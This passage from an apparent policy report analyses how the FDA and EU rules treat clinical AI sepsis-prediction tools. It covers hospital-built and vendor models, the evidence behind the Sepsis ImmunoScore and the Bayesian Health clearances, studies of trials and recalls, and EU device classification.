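When a hospital or university builds its own tool, it is the manufacturer in the ordinary sense, because it designed the software and decided what it was for. COMPOSER, San Diego's sepsis tool, roughly fits this description. According to Gary Weissman, a senior fellow at Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, most academic centres nevertheless consider their own systems exempt from FDA oversight because they think it covers only firms that market across state lines.

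A hospital has two main arguments that its own tools are exempt from 510(k) clearance, but neither is secure. First, the Act excuses licensed practitioners from registering if they make devices solely for use in their own practice, and anyone who need not register need not seek clearance. Second, "commercial distribution" means holding or offering a device for sale, and the hospital sells nothing. A hospital corporation is not obviously a licensed practitioner, though, and a model that scores every patient in several departments is very different from an instrument that a doctor adapts for the clinic. The argument that a tool never crosses state lines is weaker still, because the Act presumes a connection with interstate commerce whenever the government brings an enforcement case about a device. The FDA guidance does not resolve the question because it sorts software by function and does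 not address other legal requirements for devices.

Laboratory tests offer the closest parallel. For decades the FDA maintained that a test designed and used within a single laboratory was a device, but it generally chose not to enforce the device rules for these tests. It later issued a regulation to phase out that policy, but a federal court in Texas struck the regulation down in March 2025, holding that such tests are professional services, not devices. A hospital could make the same argument about a prediction model, but the argument would be weaker. Congress has already addressed software functions in the device provisions, in section 520(o), and the court gave weight to a separate federal statute that governs laboratories, which has no equivalent for hospital algorithms.

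Sharing a model considerably weakens a hospital's legal position. In *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020*, the lawyer Tonya Newman advised that a hospital developing and sharing software that calculates insulin doses should probably seek FDA approval first. She added that a patient's lawyers would likely use the lack of approval against the hospital in a malpractice case. For many hospitals, such a case may be a more realistic concern than FDA enforcement.

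The FDA is not known to have taken action against a hospital over a prediction model the hospital built itself. In *Bridging the gap*, Corso, Kim and colleagues describe "low-intensity enforcement" of the rules on decision support generally. They say health systems know that some of the software they use falls under FDA oversight, but that weak enforcement and ambiguous rules keep existing practices in place. As a first step, they propose public disclosure of the decision support tools in use, which would at least let outsiders count them.

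A hospital's research team may first encounter FDA standards through its institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports that these boards have used FDA standards to judge the risk of studies involving AI because they lacked other guidance. Researchers and AI companies can therefore face more scrutiny than a vendor of medical record systems whose model does the same job.

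### Alerts supplied inside the record system

When an alert comes with the electronic record system, the vendor is the manufacturer, because it designed the model and defined its purpose. The hospital usually chooses the threshold, the wards and the staff who see the warning, but it is still only a user if the vendor designed the product to be set up that way. A hospital that adds inputs or trains the model on its own records has begun to design the software too, so both it and the vendor could count as manufacturers. Section 1006 does not excuse the vendor, because the vendor is not a practitioner, and it does not make an uncleared alert a legally marketed device.

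The Epic Sepsis Model is the most prominent example. As of December 2026, there is no documented FDA clearance of the model or FDA action against Epic over it. Epic does not appear to have publicly explained why the model would not need clearance. The FDA has not published a ruling on the model, but it closely matches example C.11 in the guidance, just as alerts that detect deterioration from hourly readings match C.24. Epic could dispute the guidance, but the FDA probably considers the model a device.

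The clearance that MedCity News reported supports that reading. The FDA granted it to Bayesian Health, the Johns Hopkins spin-off behind TREWS, for a system that works much as Epic's does. According to Healthcare Dive, the system analyses vital signs, laboratory results, medications and the patient's complaint on arrival, and puts a flag such as "sepsis risk high" in the record. The clearance letter from the FDA (2026) places it in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, as software that aids the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis. In CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, company officials said that no earlier FDA-cleared AI device detected sepsis before a clinician suspected it. If they are right, Epic's model, which is also meant to detect sepsis that early, had no clearance when Bayesian received its own.

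Bayesian's product was in daily use long before the FDA authorised it. 24x7's *FDA approves AI early warning system hospital sepsis detection* dates the product's deployment at Cleveland Clinic and other health systems to 2023, under the FDA's breakthrough designation. That designation gives a promising device faster review and more contact with FDA staff, but does not authorise sale.

The FDA does not extend enforcement discretion to urgent alerts, so a vendor of an uncleared sepsis alert is relying on the agency's inaction. The FDA could begin enforcement without withdrawing any policy. Scrutiny has so far come mainly from researchers. A 2021 study found that Epic's sepsis tool had an AUROC of 0.63, which is a poor result. MedTech Dive misreported this as the tool correctly predicting sepsis only 63% of the time, but AUROC does not measure the share of correct predictions.

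Some vendors try to keep their products outside device law. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) describes companies that avoid explicit medical claims for this reason, and others that discontinued promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation. Reason Foundation is a think tank that favours lighter regulation, and its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argue that developers remove urgent alerts and exact probabilities to avoid device regulation, which leaves clinicians with weaker tools. Developers do have an incentive to make such changes, although hiding the percentage would probably not take a sepsis tool outside device law.

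HIT Consultant (2025) describes a federal health-IT rule that applies to tools supplied by the record system's developer, but not to third-party or hospital-built tools. A hospital may therefore be entitled to information about a record-system vendor's model that nobody has to compile for the hospital's own models. To check the vendor model's device status, the hospital should ask the vendor in writing for a clearance number, an FDA reply to a 513(g) request, or the vendor's own analysis of the four criteria.

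### Cleared devices used beyond their label, or retrained

FDA clearance covers particular uses. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) lists patients for whom the tool is not validated, including children, women in labour or maternity care, people within 90 minutes of surgery and trauma patients who have not been stabilised. Patients from several of these groups pass through an emergency department every day. The device is also not intended for monitoring a sepsis patient's response to treatment.

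If the alert fires for a woman in labour and her doctor decides to take it seriously, section 1006 protects that decision, and Bayesian remains the manufacturer. The company may not promote the tool for maternity care, but under a 2021 FDA regulation, merely knowing that doctors use it there does not create a new intended use. The law is less clear if the hospital turns the alert on for the whole maternity ward, because no practitioner has then chosen the device for a particular patient, although one will decide how to respond to each alert. The clinical risk is clearer, because pulse and white-cell count both rise in normal labour and a model not validated on these patients could therefore give many false alarms.

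FDA regulations treat anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use as a remanufacturer, with a manufacturer's obligations. Retraining a model on local patients probably counts as such a change because it alters which patients the software flags, and the retrained version may no longer be the legally marketed device that section 1006 protects. Moving a threshold within the range the maker allows should not count.

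Under guidance that the FDA finalised in 2025, a company may include a plan for some future changes to its tool, called a predetermined change control plan, in its application. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, the plan must describe the intended modifications, how the company will validate them and their possible effects. It can include adaptations for individual hospitals, but it does not protect a hospital that makes changes outside the plan. The Bipartisan Policy Center says that makers still have limited room to update a model or widen its uses without a new submission. A hospital whose patients have changed may therefore have to choose between a cleared model that has become less accurate and a retrained one that the FDA has not reviewed. There is no documented FDA action against a hospital for retraining a cleared prediction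 tool.

### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, who was FDA commissioner when the agency issued its first draft guidance on decision support in 2017, argues that Congress should create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. These models would be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. He made the proposal in a 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, which RAPS summarises in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts told RAPS that they support the plan. The plan depends on several premises, some much easier to defend than others.

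Device law suits these models badly. Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, criticised the FDA's approach. Craven (2025), in *Gottlieb*, reports his complaint that the agency classified AI tools as devices regardless of intended use, particularly inside record systems. That overstates the guidance, under which classification depends on what the maker intends the software to do. Penn LDI gives a stronger reason in its account of a 2024 commentary by Weissman, Daniel Herman and Jenna Reece. The FDA mostly evaluates products that stay the same, but a model's accuracy shifts with the patients and even with how a hospital defines its data, which a single review before sale cannot detect.

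The argument also requires that leaving the models unregulated is unacceptable. This premise is the easiest to accept, because a hospital-built sepsis alert can miss as many patients as a commercial one, and an outside body may not check it.

Herman and his co-authors suggest an intermediate approach modeled on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal rules for laboratories. CLIA makes a named laboratory director accountable, requires staff to verify and monitor tests where they use them, and adds outside inspection. Its requirements increase with a test's complexity and the harm an error could do, so a test for a heart attack needs much more oversight than a pregnancy test. An emergency department could likewise oversee a sepsis alert more closely than an admission forecast. Herman and his co-authors concede that nobody has settled who would pay, and they expect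 record-system vendors to object.

It is debatable whether Gottlieb's proposal needs an Act of Congress. The FDA could announce enforcement discretion for hospital-built models on its own, but it could also withdraw it, and the laboratory ruling shows that a court may rule against an agency that extends its authority without Congress. Penn LDI mentions other proposals to require local oversight through existing rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which pays hospitals and already administers CLIA. Those rules might achieve much of what Gottlieb wants without new legislation.

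The weakest premise is that academic centres deserve their own category. UC San Diego, which would presumably benefit from one, has asked for a single approach for all developers because models with equivalent functions carry similar risks. Patients with sepsis have no reason to accept less protection at a teaching hospital than elsewhere. Gottlieb's supporters could answer that good local testing protects these patients better than a clearance based on other hospitals' records. They may be right, but only if someone enforces the testing.

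Small hospitals may struggle to oversee these tools. OR Manager (2025) summarises a JAMA article by legal scholars at Harvard and Boston University about voluntary guidance that asks hospitals to form AI committees, validate models on local patients and keep monitoring them. The scholars thought that large academic centres might manage this, but that for many hospitals it may be only an aspiration. Restricting the framework to academic centres avoids imposing duties that a community hospital cannot meet, but the community hospital then gains nothing unless it can borrow a model from a larger neighbour. If it does, it would be using a model built for another hospital's patients without the staff to check it.

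Successful models are likely to spread beyond the institutions that develop them. TREWS began in a Johns Hopkins laboratory, and by 2023 its commercial successor was running in Ohio, California and New York State. A lighter regime for academic models would therefore need a firm rule about when a model no longer qualifies. The EU has such a rule for devices that hospitals make themselves. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that hospitals currently may not transfer these devices to another legal entity. Congress could instead require FDA review before a second institution uses a model. That would deal with the spread of untested software, but it would also bring back the cost and delay that lead hospitals to build their own.

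## What evidence the FDA requires before a tool is sold

What a company must prove to get the FDA's permission to sell a prediction tool depends on which of three routes it takes. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. Companies obtained 1,553 of them (96.2%) by 510(k) clearance, 40 by De Novo classification and 21 by premarket approval. The list is incomplete. It also counts each newly authorised version of a product separately, but the 510(k) share was still 95.1% when Alshahrani merged the versions.

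### What a company must prove on each route

A company filing a 510(k) must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a particular device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and that the differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The process does not require evidence that the predicate improved patients' health. Under the Act, the FDA may request only the information it needs for this comparison, and it must consider the least burdensome way for the company to supply that information.

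De Novo classification is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. All devices are subject to general controls, such as registration, labelling rules and malfunction reporting. The FDA decides whether these, together with any special controls it writes for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If they do, later products of the same type can use the 510(k) route. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants had led to 181 later clearances, 85 of them under a 2018 classification for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery on a scan.

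Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The company must supply its own evidence that the device is safe and effective, and cannot rely on similarity to a predicate device. That evidence usually includes clinical studies, although studies of a diagnostic product may measure accuracy rather than patient outcomes. The FDA has put sepsis prediction software in the middle risk class, so its makers do not need premarket approval.

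De Novo and 510(k) applicants seldom need a trial showing that patients do better, because the evidence required depends on what they claim. The maker of a sepsis tool usually claims only that the software helps staff assess a patient's risk, not that it prevents deaths. Researchers can test that claim from records by comparing the tool's output with doctors' later judgement of who had sepsis. FDA regulations define effectiveness as providing "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of patients, and a critic could argue that an alert nobody acts on provides none. In practice the FDA accepts correct identification of the illness as the clinically significant result. Thermometer makers likewise don't have to prove that taking temperatures saves lives, though the comparison is less convincing for an alert, which interrupts staff who did not ask for it and can do harm if they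 follow it when it is wrong.

### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

Prenosis, a Chicago company, applied for De Novo classification of its Sepsis ImmunoScore in May 2023. The FDA granted it on 2 April 2024, eleven months later, although the Act allows 120 days. MedTech Dive reported that the ImmunoScore was the first AI tool the agency had authorised for predicting and diagnosing sepsis.

In its classification order, the FDA (2024) describes software with a narrow intended use. It is for patients in the emergency department or hospital whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. It helps staff assess whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, and they must use it alongside other laboratory findings and their own assessment. A doctor orders it and gets one result, as with a laboratory test.

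According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the software uses up to 22 measurements and produces no score if any of 12 essential ones is missing. Two of the 12 are procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, blood markers of infection and inflammation that hospitals do not routinely measure in patients being assessed for sepsis. The software outputs a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk bands. A score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis, though users could easily read it that way.

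The main evidence was a retrospective study of prospectively collected data on 746 adults. Staff at three hospitals had enrolled patients and stored blood samples as the patients arrived, and Prenosis later tested its finished algorithm on those data. Three physicians reviewed each patient's record without seeing the score, and the majority view decided whether the patient had had sepsis. For the tool to succeed, the share of patients with sepsis had to rise from each band to the next. The confidence intervals for the low and high bands could not overlap, nor could those for the medium and very high bands. The tool met this target, and its AUROC was 0.81 against a goal of 0.75.

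| Risk band (score) | Patients | Sepsis within 24 hours | Intensive care within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 12.2) | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 11 (4.7%) | 0 |
| Medium (12.2 to under 30.6) | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 20 (12.7%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| High (30.6 to under 87.2) | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 71 (25.7%) | 24 (8.7%) |
| Very high (87.2 and over) | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 18 (54.5%) | 6 (18.2%) |

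The bands separate patients well, but calling this "prediction" overstates what the tool does, because 99 of the 151 patients with sepsis in the table had developed it before the software gave its result. Of the 52 who developed it afterwards, 13 were in the low or medium band. The bands contain only 698 of the 746 patients, possibly because some lacked essential measurements. A hospital that does not measure procalcitonin promptly can expect similar gaps.

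The FDA was concerned about the seven patients with sepsis in the low band, because a falsely reassuring score could delay treatment. Further analysis showed that none of the seven died, compared with 12.8% of all patients with sepsis, and the agency concluded that patients whose risk the tool underestimates tend to be less ill. Seven patients are too few to support much of a conclusion, since even if each had faced the average risk of death, there was a 38% chance that all seven would survive. Because the study was retrospective, it also could not test whether a low score leads doctors to hold back antibiotics.

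The validation was also only partly independent of the tool's development. Two of the three hospitals, Jesse Brown in Chicago and Beaumont in Michigan, appear in the decision summary's list of tuning sites, although the summary describes all three as separate from the hospitals that supplied training and tuning data. Only Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, with 370 of the 746 patients, was new to the developers, so about half of the study tested how well the tool works at an unfamiliar hospital. The overlap in hospitals does not mean that any patient appeared in both datasets.

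*The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026), published after the authorisation, compares the tool with common blood markers and clinical scores in 6,027 adults. This group is much larger, but the study is observational and again measures accuracy.

### The special controls for sepsis software

The FDA set seven special controls for the new device type in 21 CFR 880.6316. Every later product of this type must meet them, so they are in effect the US evidence standard for sepsis prediction.

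| Special control | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Clinical performance testing | Test the device across the intended patients and conditions of use, on representative data of the range and quality that hospitals will have. Justify clinically the method for deciding who had sepsis, and describe how reviewers applied it to the training and test data. Report objective measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with demographic summaries of patients and clinicians. Give results by indication, site, demographic group and data-acquisition system. Justify the performance goals clinically. Keep test data separate from training data. Report all adverse events. |
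| 2. Non-clinical testing | Establish how precise the inputs must be, whether outputs are reproducible when inputs vary slightly, how missing inputs affect the result, and whether any risk score moves consistently in one direction. |
| 3. Software | Provide verification, validation and a hazard analysis. |
| 4. Human factors | Show that the intended users can operate the device safely and interpret its results correctly in the intended setting. |
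| 5. Display | Accompany each output with the information needed to interpret it, including the data summaries, validation results and explanation of inputs and outputs that control 6 requires. |
| 6. Labelling | Summarise the development and validation data, including sources, sites, sample sizes and patient characteristics, and explain how reviewers identified sepsis. Give the validation results and name groups for whom the device may perform differently. Describe inputs, outputs and their interpretation. List hardware and operating system requirements. Describe situations in which performance may fall. State that the output must not be the sole basis for determining sepsis or its risk, and that the device is not for monitoring response to treatment. |
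| 7. Plan for performance after sale | Regularly assess accuracy and generalisability in real use. Set out how to collect and analyse data, detect changes in performance, find their sources, and assess their effect on safety and effectiveness. Set out how to tell users about the device's current performance. |

These requirements are demanding for an accuracy study, and many published models would fail them. However, they set no minimum sensitivity and allow entirely retrospective data. The FDA has asked for more from makers of sepsis blood tests like IntelliSep, a related type of product. According to Innolitics' *IntelliSep test*, they must document a prospective clinical study or, if appropriate, results from an equivalent set of samples.

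The FDA also listed the health risks that each control is supposed to reduce. One is overreliance on the device, which includes automation bias. For that risk, it listed a human factors assessment, labelling and the design of the display, but not clinical performance testing. A usability test that shows a nurse understands "high risk" does not show whether the nurse will stop looking for a clot in the lung after reading those words.

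Control 7 is probably the most useful for a hospital. It requires makers to have a procedure for telling users how the device currently performs, so a buyer can ask for the latest figures and the date of the last assessment.

### The Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device

Bayesian Health could use the 510(k) route because it named an existing product, the ImmunoScore, as its predicate, although the two are used very differently. The ImmunoScore uses 22 measurements to give one result for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis. Bayesian's software uses 115 inputs to monitor adults throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and displays a single flag. In its 510(k) summary, Bayesian argues that both products share the intended use of helping professionals assess the risk of sepsis, and that their differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.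 This argument works only if "intended use" has a fairly general meaning. Alerts about patients nobody was worried about seem to raise questions about false alarms that a test ordered by a doctor does not.

The clinical study covered 7,732 hospital encounters (emergency visits or admissions) by 7,298 patients at four hospitals. A computer first screened out encounters with no sign of infection or sepsis-related organ damage. Physicians then reviewed the rest, along with a sample of those the computer had excluded. Bayesian reported positive and negative percent agreement, which correspond to sensitivity and specificity. Statisticians prefer the agreement terms when the reference standard, here a review of records, is imperfect.

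Positive agreement was 79.4% (185 of 233 encounters), with a 95% confidence interval of 74.2% to 84.6%. Negative agreement was 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499), with an interval of 88.8% to 90.2%. Bayesian had decided in advance that the lower end of each interval had to exceed 80%. Negative agreement met this criterion, but positive agreement fell short by 5.8 percentage points. To pass, the device would have needed to identify roughly 198 of the 233 encounters.

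The FDA cleared the device despite the failure, which Bayesian acknowledges in its summary. Bayesian writes there that "the totality of device performance, including flag-level performance" established substantial equivalence. Companies write these summaries, and the clearance letter from the FDA (2026) records only the conclusion, so the published explanation is the company's account of the decision. The law allowed the agency to clear the device because the 80% figure was the company's own goal, and the statutory question was whether the device was as safe and effective as the ImmunoScore.

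Flag-level performance is an odd remedy for this failure, because it concerns false alarms and the failed criterion concerned missed patients. Of the device's 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct, so staff would see between seven and eight false flags for every true one. Bayesian's explanation for the low percentage is sound, since only about 3% of the encounters involved sepsis, compared with more than 20% in the ImmunoScore study. A measure that does not depend directly on how common sepsis is makes the comparison fairer. Bayesian's flags were 7.6 times as frequent in encounters with sepsis as in those without, while the corresponding ratio for the ImmunoScore's top two bands was 2.4. But Bayesian's software had an easier task, because many emergency patients have no infection, whereas everyone in the ImmunoScore study was a suspected case.

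The study also gives little information about early warning. A flag counted as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so a flag 20 hours after onset could still count. The summary gives no figure for how many flags came before onset or before a doctor first suspected sepsis. Its clinical evidence also includes no comparison of patients treated with and without the tool, although researchers have published a mortality study of TREWS, the tool's predecessor.

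### How many authorised devices have trials

The two sepsis tools are typical in lacking a trial of patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's pages on each device, checked them by hand and searched for related publications. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to what they call registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three (0.2% of all devices) had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute.

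Four of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted are retrospective by their own breakdown of study designs, which leaves 30 prospective ones. They acknowledge that they may also have undercounted, because their method depends on the FDA's pages mentioning a trial and can miss trials that began after clearance or that the maker did not cite. The denominator includes many products for which nobody would expect a mortality trial. Alshahrani classed about a quarter of the authorisations as imaging systems, such as scanners that use AI to reduce noise in the picture. The share of risk-prediction tools with outcome trials could therefore be well above 0.2% and still be very small.

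Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the lack of trials on incentives more than negligence. Investors reward clearance, insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not outcomes improve, and a product may have changed by the time a trial ends. They propose three stages of evidence: retrospective validation on diverse data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then an outcome trial with at least 2,000. They justify the 500-patient minimum partly by noting that most existing trials are smaller, which supports running larger trials but doesn't explain why the minimum should be 500.

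A sepsis trial would need far more than 2,000 patients. By the usual calculation (80% power, 5% significance), it would need about 8,100 patients with sepsis to detect the 1.9-percentage-point fall in mortality estimated for COMPOSER. At the 3% sepsis rate in Bayesian's study, finding that many would require about 270,000 encounters, and a cluster-randomised trial would need more. Only a large group of hospitals could run a trial of that size, and a company that can obtain clearance without such a trial has little commercial reason to pay for it.

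### What recalls can and cannot show

To look for the consequences of limited evidence, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in a total of 182 recall events, 79 of which (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

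The later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The raw recall rates were 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for devices without one and 7.2% for devices whose public documents left this unclear. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, the estimated hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high when this information was missing, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly protective one. They still reported an association because they had decided to count any factor with at least an 80% probability of increasing the risk. Both teams started from the FDA's list, so the second study does not test the finding on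 a separate set of products.

Neither study proves that missing clinical studies cause recalls, and product type is one plausible alternative explanation. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware, against 2.1% of standalone software, and this difference remained large after adjustment. A manufacturer can sell a scanner without a clinical study of its AI feature, then recall the scanner because of an electrical fault. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, and the recalls they counted included some for physical and biochemical hazards. They also found that publicly traded companies accounted for 53.2% of devices but 91.8% of recalls. That could reflect pressure to launch early, as they suggest, or wider sales and more thorough monitoring.

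Both teams relied on what companies and the FDA had made public, so they may have missed unpublished research. Recalls are an especially poor measure of harm from prediction tools. When a sepsis model misses a patient who then dies, the death looks like any other death from sepsis, and nobody may think to report the software. A tool with no recalls could be safe, little used or badly monitored.

Lee and colleagues counted an average of 3.4 recalls per device without validation, 1.9 with retrospective validation and 2.0 with prospective validation. These results suggest that devices with some reported testing do better than those with none, but that prospective testing adds no further advantage. Even if the link between validation and fewer recalls were causal, it would not establish the value of prospective trials. A hospital can reasonably treat missing validation as a warning sign, but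 it should not infer that a tool with a retrospective study is safe or that one without a study is defective.

### Changing a tool after clearance

All this evidence concerns the version the company submitted. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the company can later make the changes described in it without another submission, provided they achieve the results the plan requires. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

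For a sepsis tool, the plan might allow retraining each year on recent patients if sensitivity on a new test set stays above a stated level. If the retrained model falls short, the company may not release it under the plan. In Bayesian's 510(k), by contrast, the FDA could weigh a missed criterion against other results. A competitor that later uses the tool as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version changed under the plan.

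These plans keep a tool's accuracy under review but do not normally add evidence of benefit, because their tests are usually of the same kind as those in the original submission. It is hard to say how many companies use them. Alshahrani found only two device names on the FDA's list that mention a plan, but names are not a reliable way to count them. A hospital can look up a product in the FDA's public 510(k) database, which records whether the agency authorised a plan for it. Bayesian's clearance letter does not mention a plan.

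### Guidance withdrawn and guidance proposed

On 7 January 2026, the day after it revised its decision support policy, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Regulators from several countries had written the guidance together. It advised makers to show that the software's output has a valid association with the patient's condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the output is accurate and useful in the intended patients. It recommended stronger evidence for riskier uses but did not require a trial of patient outcomes.

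Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presents both the withdrawal and the revised policy as meant to clarify the rules and help companies bring products to market faster and at lower cost. The claim about clarity fits the revised policy better than the withdrawal, which removed a general account of good evidence. The withdrawal should have little effect on sepsis tools, because their special controls are binding and more detailed than the guidance was. It could have a larger effect on a tool with no special controls of its own, such as a new kind of deterioration score, because its maker now has less guidance for planning a study. The FDA published draft guidance on AI device submissions in January 2025, and Alshahrani still describes it as a draft in November 2026.

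Generative AI, which produces text or other content, is even harder to evaluate with these methods. A sepsis model gives a score that researchers can compare with a diagnosis, but a language model can respond to the same patient in many different words. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA outlined a possible way to rate the risk of such devices on two axes and use the rating to help determine what it expects from the maker. It also suggested a "competency assessment", modelled loosely on the training and examination of doctors. The device would first take benchmark tests outside clinical care, then undergo "clinical confirmation" to check that it performs as intended before it reaches patients. Monitoring after sale would be stricter for riskier products. The paper also covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many such products run on, and agentic systems,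 which can carry out several steps on their own.

The paper creates no requirements, and the FDA accepted comments on it until 19 October 2026, but the comparison with doctors suggests what kind of evidence the agency has in mind. Medical boards rely on examinations, supervised practice and the power to withdraw a licence, and do not require a trial showing that patients survive longer in a new doctor's care. Supervision works partly because a junior doctor treats a limited number of patients and a senior colleague can notice a pattern of mistakes. A faulty model can make the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, and each hospital may see only one or two of the cases.

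## What the European Union and the United Kingdom require

To sell a sepsis alert in the European Union, a company must show that the product meets the Medical Device Regulation, even if the FDA has already cleared it. The company assembles this case itself and may reuse its study data. No EU agency approves such software, but for all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body checks the company's case. Notified bodies are organisations designated by national authorities, and the company pays for their work. If the assessment succeeds, the company can put the CE mark on the product and sell it in every member state.

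### Whether the alert is a device, and in which class

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It covers software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, including diagnosis, prediction and prognosis. It has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support, so a tool remains a device even if a doctor has time to review the basis for its output. The EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted the older law broadly, holding in 2017 that software using a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a device, even though it did not act on the patient's body.

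The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on guidance, does not count software as a medical device if it only stores, transmits or searches records, or if it does not serve individual patients. A forecast of how many beds a hospital will need by midnight is therefore probably not a device, but a sepsis alert is. If the output depends largely on laboratory results, as it may in the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the software could instead fall under the companion regulation on diagnostic tests, which has its own classes.

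The EU Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes, in rising order of risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa by default, in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Read literally, the rule puts a sepsis alert in class III, because a wrong decision not to give antibiotics could kill the patient.

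The coordination group's guidance is more lenient. It accounts for how much the decision depends on the software as well as how ill the patient is, using categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators.

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
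| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The forum's definition of driving clinical management includes identifying early signs of a disease to guide the next test or treatment, which is almost exactly what a sepsis alert does, so class IIb is the most likely result. Another part of Rule 11 also puts software that monitors vital signs in class IIb if changes in those signs could mean immediate danger. Class III remains possible because the guidance does not bind courts, and one of its class III examples is software that analyses brain scans to guide treatment of acute stroke. Class III becomes more likely if the maker advertises its alert as diagnosing sepsis.

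A hospital may also be offered an alert in a lower class. The older directive let makers put much decision support in class I and declare its conformity themselves. Transitional rules let some of those products stay on sale until the end of 2028 if the maker applied to a notified body in time and has not significantly changed the design or purpose. The CE mark looks much the same under either law, so the hospital should ask which one the product was certified under.

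### What the clinical evaluation must show

Every maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, a planned and documented assessment of the clinical data on its device. For software, the coordination group's 2020 guidance divides the evidence into valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. The FDA's guidance on clinical evaluation used the same three categories, but the agency withdrew it in January 2026, leaving American makers without the general account of good evidence that European makers still have.

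Valid clinical association means that the software's output is connected with the condition. For a paper score built on blood pressure and breathing rate, the maker can show this by citing guidelines and published studies. The maker of a neural network with 115 inputs may have to demonstrate the association with new data, because no earlier literature describes the pattern the network has learned.

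To show technical performance, the maker tests whether the software reliably produces the intended output from the data it receives. The tests for a sepsis alert should include delayed laboratory results, missing measurements and a temperature entered in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Clinical performance is the software's ability to give clinically relevant results in the intended patients. Makers usually express it as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values.

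These rules do not require proof that a tool reduces deaths. The regulation defines clinical benefit to include patient-relevant outcomes "related to diagnosis" and a positive impact on patient management. An alert that correctly identifies sepsis can meet that definition, and the FDA similarly accepts accurate identification. A maker that also claims its alert reduces mortality must support that claim.

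The regulation requires a clinical investigation for implantable and class III devices, subject to exceptions. The main exception lets a maker rely on clinical data from an equivalent device. Equivalence requires similar software algorithms, which a company with a competing neural network will seldom be able to show. The company also currently needs a contract giving it access to the competitor's technical documentation. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* notes that the Commission has proposed dropping the contract but would still require "sufficient access" to the data, so the route would not become much easier.

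The maker of a class IIb sepsis alert decides how much evidence is appropriate and must justify that choice to the notified body. Existing records can be enough if they come from patients and hospitals like those where the alert will be used, contain the inputs as they would arrive in live use, and allow reviewers to establish independently who had sepsis. Records are a poor basis for claims about what staff will do, so a maker that says nurses will respond sooner or that the display prevents overreliance needs a study in which people use the tool.

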